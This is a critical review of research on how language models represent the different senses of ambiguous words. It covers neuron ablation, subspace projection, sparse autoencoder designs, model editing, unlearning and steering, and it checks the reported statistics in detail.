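Ait Hou and Hwa describe the selective ablations as 6.6 times more specific than the sense-blind one. That figure is the average of 0.66 and 2.52, divided by 0.24, so most of it comes from sense B. The result for sense A is weak, because ablating random neurons changed perplexity on sense A by 0.64, more than ablating the neurons selective for it did, though in the opposite direction. The result for sense B is much larger than that random change, but a few words could account for it, since one word whose perplexity rose by 100 would raise an average over 53 words by 1.9.

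A second measure gives better evidence because it used held-out sentences. The researchers compared the probabilities of next words that indicate a sense, such as *loan* for one sense of *bank* and *shore* for the other. GPT-2 favoured the right sense 73% of the time. Ablating selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, while ablating sense-blind ones lowered it by less than 1. The selective neurons therefore affect how the model handles the sense. But if guessing gives 50%, the model kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing after the selective neurons were ablated. We would expect this if information about sense is spread over many neurons.

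The effect also weakens in larger models. In models of up to 345 million parameters, ablating selective neurons changed the predicted probabilities three to five times as much as ablating sense-blind or random ones. In models of 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed them only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

Ratios can make small effects look large. In a test of individual words at layer 6, selective ablation was 5.5 times more specific than sense-blind ablation for *match*, but this was an increase from only 0.010 to about 0.055.

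### Removing the directions for spelling

Ait Hou and Hwa also tried to remove spelling from the activations directly. For each of 62 words, they subtracted the average activation of a synonym from the average activation of the word:

$$d_i = \bar{a}_{\text{word } i} - \bar{a}_{\text{synonym } i}$$

If a word and its synonym share a meaning, the difference between their activation vectors should mostly reflect the word form. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the 62 differences vary most. They called the space spanned by these directions the "lexical identity subspace". Projecting out a direction sets every activation vector's component along it to zero.

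They then recalculated the gap between the similarity of pairs that share only a word and the similarity of pairs that share only a meaning. This gap is the numerator of their lexical contribution ratio:

| Dimensions removed | Gap, GPT-2 | Ratio, GPT-2 | Gap, Pythia-1B | Ratio, Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.65 | 0.097 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.52 | 0.062 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.047 | 0.41 | 0.033 | 0.29 |
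| 50 | −0.028 | below 0 | −0.032 | below 0 |

They conclude that the influence of spelling is compact and removable, since 20 dimensions are less than 1% of the total. (Their main text gives the fall in the gap as 37% to 51%. Those are the falls in the ratio. The gap itself falls by about 60% in GPT-2 and 66% in Pythia-1B.)

The reversal at 50 dimensions is much less impressive than it looks. The 62 differences can span at most 62 dimensions, and removing all of those would make each word's average activation identical to its synonym's. Removing 50 comes close to that, so synonyms would look very similar whatever the differences represented, including topic, grammar or the differences in meaning that most synonyms have.

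A fair test would build the subspace from some words and measure the gap on others. Ait Hou and Hwa don't mention holding out any words, although 251 words in their main experiment had a usable synonym, so 189 should have been available besides the 62 that defined the subspace. The table's starting ratio for GPT-2 is 0.65, while the layer-by-layer figures in their main experiment average 0.48, so the table probably uses a different set of words, perhaps those same 62.

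The researchers also built a second version of the subspace from 393 pairs, using each word's nearest neighbour among GPT-2's starting vectors instead of a WordNet synonym. The overlap between the two versions was 0.19 to 0.25, compared with 0.026 for random subspaces. The two subspaces clearly have something in common, but most of each seems to depend on how the researchers chose the pairs.

According to the paper, the gap closes because removing the subspace makes same-word pairs slightly more similar and synonyms less similar, but those changes would widen the gap. Reversing the signs of both changes makes the figures match the reported gap in five of six cases, so the signs are probably wrong. Synonyms would then become more similar, as the method should ensure.

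Even if the mixing of senses were removed, that would not show whether a word's senses had become easier to separate, because the gap depends partly on how similar synonyms are.

### Correcting the count of polysemantic neurons

Another remedy leaves the model alone and changes how researchers count polysemantic neurons. The adjusted score for neuron $j$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$P_j^{\text{adj}} = P_j^{\text{raw}} - \lambda_\ell F_j, \qquad \lambda_\ell = R_{\text{lex}}(\ell)\,\bar{P}_\ell$$

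Here $P_j^{\text{raw}}$ is the usual polysemanticity score, $\bar{P}_\ell$ is the layer's average score, and $F_j$ is 1 for neurons that detect a word form and 0 for others. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the lexical contribution ratio is 0.42. If the average score there were 0.40, each form detector's score would fall by about 0.17, so a score of 0.55 would become 0.38.

Every form detector in a layer gets the same deduction, whatever else it responds to. A neuron that detects *bank* and also fires on Korean text would lose 0.17 too, so it might no longer count as polysemantic, although it clearly is.

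In GPT-2, the correction reclassified 6.5% of flagged neurons at layer 6 and 10.4% on average over all layers. Ait Hou and Hwa call this a conservative lower bound, because they counted only the 50 strongest form detectors for each word. But about nine in ten flagged neurons kept their status, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that such measures mostly flag detectors of word identity. They also report that 93% to 94% of the reclassified neurons were form detectors. Because the formula lowers only the scores of form detectors, all the reclassified neurons should be form detectors, so the figure must instead be the share that were sense-blind.

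### Does filtering neurons help with disambiguation?

If sense-blind neurons only add noise, a classifier should do better without them. Ait Hou and Hwa trained one for each of the twenty nouns in CoarseWSD-20, using different groups of neurons:

| Neurons used | GPT-2 | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Most selective quarter | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| All | 88.3% | not given |
| Sense-blind | 83.6% | 84.6% |

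Discarding three quarters of the neurons raised GPT-2's accuracy by 1.5 points. Some of that gain could come from having fewer inputs, which makes a classifier less likely to fit chance patterns in its training data. The researchers don't report a result for a random quarter of the neurons. They also don't state whether they ranked the neurons using only the training sentences. If they used the test sentences too, the 89.8% is slightly too high.

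The bottom row is the most informative. In the researchers' earlier probes on SemCor, sense-blind neurons predicted the sense only 41.9% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that these neurons carry word form and not sense. With the much larger set of sentences in CoarseWSD-20, sense-blind neurons predicted it 83.6% of the time. A neuron counts as sense-blind even if it responds slightly more to one sense, and hundreds of these slight preferences together can identify the sense well.

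The paper omits a baseline needed to judge how well the neurons do, the accuracy of always choosing a noun's most frequent sense. *Context-Aware Semantic Similarity Measurement for Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation* (2023) treats this as the strong baseline for CoarseWSD-20. *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* reports a score of 76.2 for it on a different benchmark with similarly broad senses. If it scored about the same on these twenty nouns, the sense-blind neurons would beat it by about 7 points and the selective ones by about 14.

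### Editing one sense of a word

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes a single fact in a model by altering one weight matrix in an MLP. The matrix $W$ turns the activations of that layer's neurons, $k$, into the MLP's output. Leaving out a correction that protects common patterns, the edit is

$$W' = W + u k^\top$$

The edit adds a multiple of the vector $u$ to the output. For another input with activations $k_2$, it adds $u\,(k \cdot k_2)$, so the edit also affects inputs with similar neuron activations.

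Suppose a layer has one neuron for the spelling *bank*, one for lenders and one for riversides. Its activations are $(3, 2, 0)$ at a savings bank and $(3, 0, 2)$ at a river bank. An edit aimed at the savings bank has a strength of $9 + 4 = 13$ there and 9 at the river bank, so the river bank gets 69% of the intended change. If the edit leaves the spelling neuron's weights alone, the strengths are 4 and 0, and the river bank isn't affected.

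Ait Hou and Hwa tried this kind of filter by letting ROME alter only the weights of sense-selective neurons. The gain was far smaller than in the example:

| Weights that ROME could alter | Selectivity |
|---|---|
| Sense-selective neurons | 0.540 |
| All neurons | 0.519 |
| Sense-blind neurons | 0.512 |

The largest improvement at any layer was 0.046. The overall difference is statistically significant ($p = 0.002$), but it may still be too small to be useful. The paper doesn't define the selectivity score. If it is the share of the total change that falls on the intended sense, then even the filtered edits changed the other sense nearly as much as the intended one. The paper also doesn't report whether the filtered edits changed the intended prediction as strongly as ordinary ones, and a weaker edit would do less damage elsewhere.

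The small gap between the top and bottom rows suggests that the two groups of neurons are less different than their names imply. This fits the classifier results, where sense-blind neurons carried a good deal of information about sense.

### Could SAEs learn features for senses?

Filtering works on neurons that already exist. Ait Hou and Hwa suggest that SAE training could instead include a penalty for lexical identity, but they didn't try it. Such a penalty might make reconstruction worse, since the activations contain the spelling and the SAE has to reconstruct it.

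Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, represent the spelling separately. They estimated that 35% to 45% of the features in Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens. Their own design adds a table with one learned vector for each token $t$:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

Suppose the word *bank*, used to mean a savings bank, has the activation vector $(3, 4, 0.2)$, where the second entry represents the word's spelling. If the table supplies $(0, 4, 0)$, the features only have to reconstruct $(3, 0, 0.2)$, and one feature for money is nearly enough. Features can still respond to the spelling, because the encoder receives the whole vector, but training encourages this less.

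In GPT-2 small, tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active features. In a small blind study, Dooms and Wilhelm rated the complexity of features from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). The average rating was 1.7 for features of a TopK SAE and 3.0 for features of its tokenized version. Dooms and Wilhelm treat these ratings as preliminary and didn't test word senses.

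The table gives every use of an ambiguous word such as *bank* the same vector, so training should move that vector towards the word's average use. If 90% of uses are financial, the vector may include much of the financial sense along with the spelling. The SAE would then have little need for a financial feature at *bank*, and a monitor looking for that feature might miss the most common uses of the word.

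Other designs arrange features in a hierarchy. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes a small top-level SAE for general concepts, with more small SAEs for finer distinctions within them. "Dog", for example, could have breeds below it. This might suit polysemous words, with the word as the parent and its senses as the children. But the hierarchy could equally group features by meaning, with lenders in general as the parent and *bank* and *building society* as the children.

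*Tree SAE* (2026) adds a stricter test for pairs of parent and child features. The parent must be active wherever the child is, and both directions must help to reconstruct the child's concept. The score is

$$S = \min\big(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\big)$$

where $d_c^*$ is the true direction of the child's concept, and $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the directions of the two features. Let the child be *bank* in its financial sense, with direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and assume that the SAE has found it exactly. A parent for the spelling, $(0, 1, 0)$, gives a score of 0.8, and a parent for money, $(1, 0, 0)$, gives 0.6. Both have a positive score, so the condition can't tell a family of meanings from a family of spellings. It could still reduce feature absorption.

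A third approach uses the fact that topics last longer than words. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) divides the features into two groups and trains one group to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens. That group tends to represent meaning and context, while the other represents syntax. Wang and colleagues, whose SAEs average activations over whole passages, trained one version to predict the neighbouring passage. In searches for passages from the same document that shared few words, this version placed the right one among the top five results 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for a temporal SAE.

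These methods separate topics from words, which isn't the same as separating senses. A feature for *bank* meaning a lender should be active at *bank* and inactive at the next word. Training for consistency between neighbouring words would therefore discourage it, but not a topic feature, which would be active at both words.

### PolySAE

The other designs add feature directions together, and Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, also let features interact. They keep the ordinary encoder but add products of feature activations to the decoder:

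$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i a_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, c_{ij} + \cdots$$

Feature $i$ has activation $z_i$ and direction $a_i$. The extra direction $c_{ij}$ contributes only when features $i$ and $j are both active, and a further term covers groups of three. In one of the paper's examples, features for *star* and *coffee* combine to represent Starbucks, whose meaning isn't simply the sum of the two.

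In the same way, a model could represent the riverside sense of *bank* only through the interaction between a feature for the word's spelling and a feature for rivers. The labels "the word *bank*" and "rivers" would be accurate, but someone searching the labels for "riverbanks" would find nothing, because no single feature would stand for that sense.

The researchers tested PolySAE on six classification tasks, including news topics, professions and programming languages, using the single best feature for each. With TopK SAEs, the average F1 rose from 67.1 to 77.9 in GPT-2 small, but only from 67.7 to 68.4 in Gemma 2 2B. None of the tasks involved word senses.

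They also measured how well feature pairs could steer GPT-2. Steering with PolySAE made the intended word more likely than it was without steering for 230 of 324 combinations of concept and prompt. However, the steering vector was the sum of two ordinary feature directions, $a_i + a_j$, so this experiment doesn't test the interaction terms. PS-Eval, the benchmark Minegishi and colleagues built from ambiguous words, would be an easy first test for PolySAE, because PolySAE's encoder still gives an ordinary list of feature activations.

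### What happens to the other senses?

The clearest evidence of damage to other uses of a word comes from unlearning, the attempt to make a model forget specific facts. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made Llama 3.2 3B forget the 1986 Challenger disaster. They then asked it ten harmless questions containing "Challenger", on subjects such as the ocean's Challenger Deep, the Dodge car and the letters in the word.

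One method, RMU, trains the model to turn its activations on the unwanted topic into a random vector. The trained model answered all ten questions with gibberish. With "challenger" in lowercase, its answers were readable but often wrong. Capitalised and lowercase spellings are usually different tokens, so the model seems to have learned to react to one token.

RMU also failed to remove the facts about the disaster, and suppressed them only when a question spelled out its name. The model gave 4% of the facts when questions named the disaster, but when questions gave a fact and asked which event it belonged to, it answered correctly for all of them.

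Other methods did less damage of this kind. JensUn, which trains the model to answer "No idea", added a stray "No" to the answers to six of the ten capitalised questions and two of the lowercase ones. PDU and the researchers' own JensUn++ gave fluent answers to all the questions, but fluent answers could still be wrong. For example, PDU's model answered that *E* is the first letter to appear twice in "Challenger".

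Peleg and colleagues conclude that training should include harmless questions with the same words. Their results give this little support, at least for JensUn++. Its accuracy on such questions was 62% when the training data included them and 68% when it didn't, compared with 70% for the original model. The researchers suggest that other training questions already contained "Challenger" in harmless contexts.

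Steering could cause similar damage. Ait Hou and Hwa warn that steering with an SAE feature that does not distinguish between a word's senses will affect all of them, but they did not test this. Their experiments altered neurons and weights instead.

Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards one word and away from a related one. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who studied whole passages.) They made their vectors from lists of clues, as in a guessing game. The clues for *bank* included *teller* and *account*, and those for *treasury* included *bonds* and *reserve*. They averaged the model's activations after each kind of list and used the difference between the two averages as the vector. For comparison, they made another vector by subtracting the starting vector of *treasury* from that of *bank*.

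Given "The government moved public reserves to the", the unsteered model continued with "treasury". The clue-based vector changed this to "bank for safekeeping". The vector made from starting vectors changed it to "bank of the river", and the text went on to describe a rising flood. That vector contains no context, so it could make the spelling "bank" more likely without specifying a sense. This is only one example. The researchers also added both vectors at layer 11 with settings chosen for the clue-based one, which may have disadvantaged the other.

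Across 15 nouns, the clue-based vectors raised perplexity on unrelated text by only 0.08 on average, compared with 1.42 for the other kind. But the unrelated text was about other subjects, such as clinics, and didn't use the target words in other senses, so the researchers didn't measure whether steering towards *bank* the lender makes the model worse at writing about riversides. They had also looked for nouns with one dominant sense, though it isn't clear how *bank* qualified, since WordNet lists the riverside first and their clues are all financial.

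Comparing the directions for two senses may not be enough to predict such damage. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the effects. The study covered behaviours rather than word senses, but if the same is true of senses, steering one sense could affect another even when their directions are very different.
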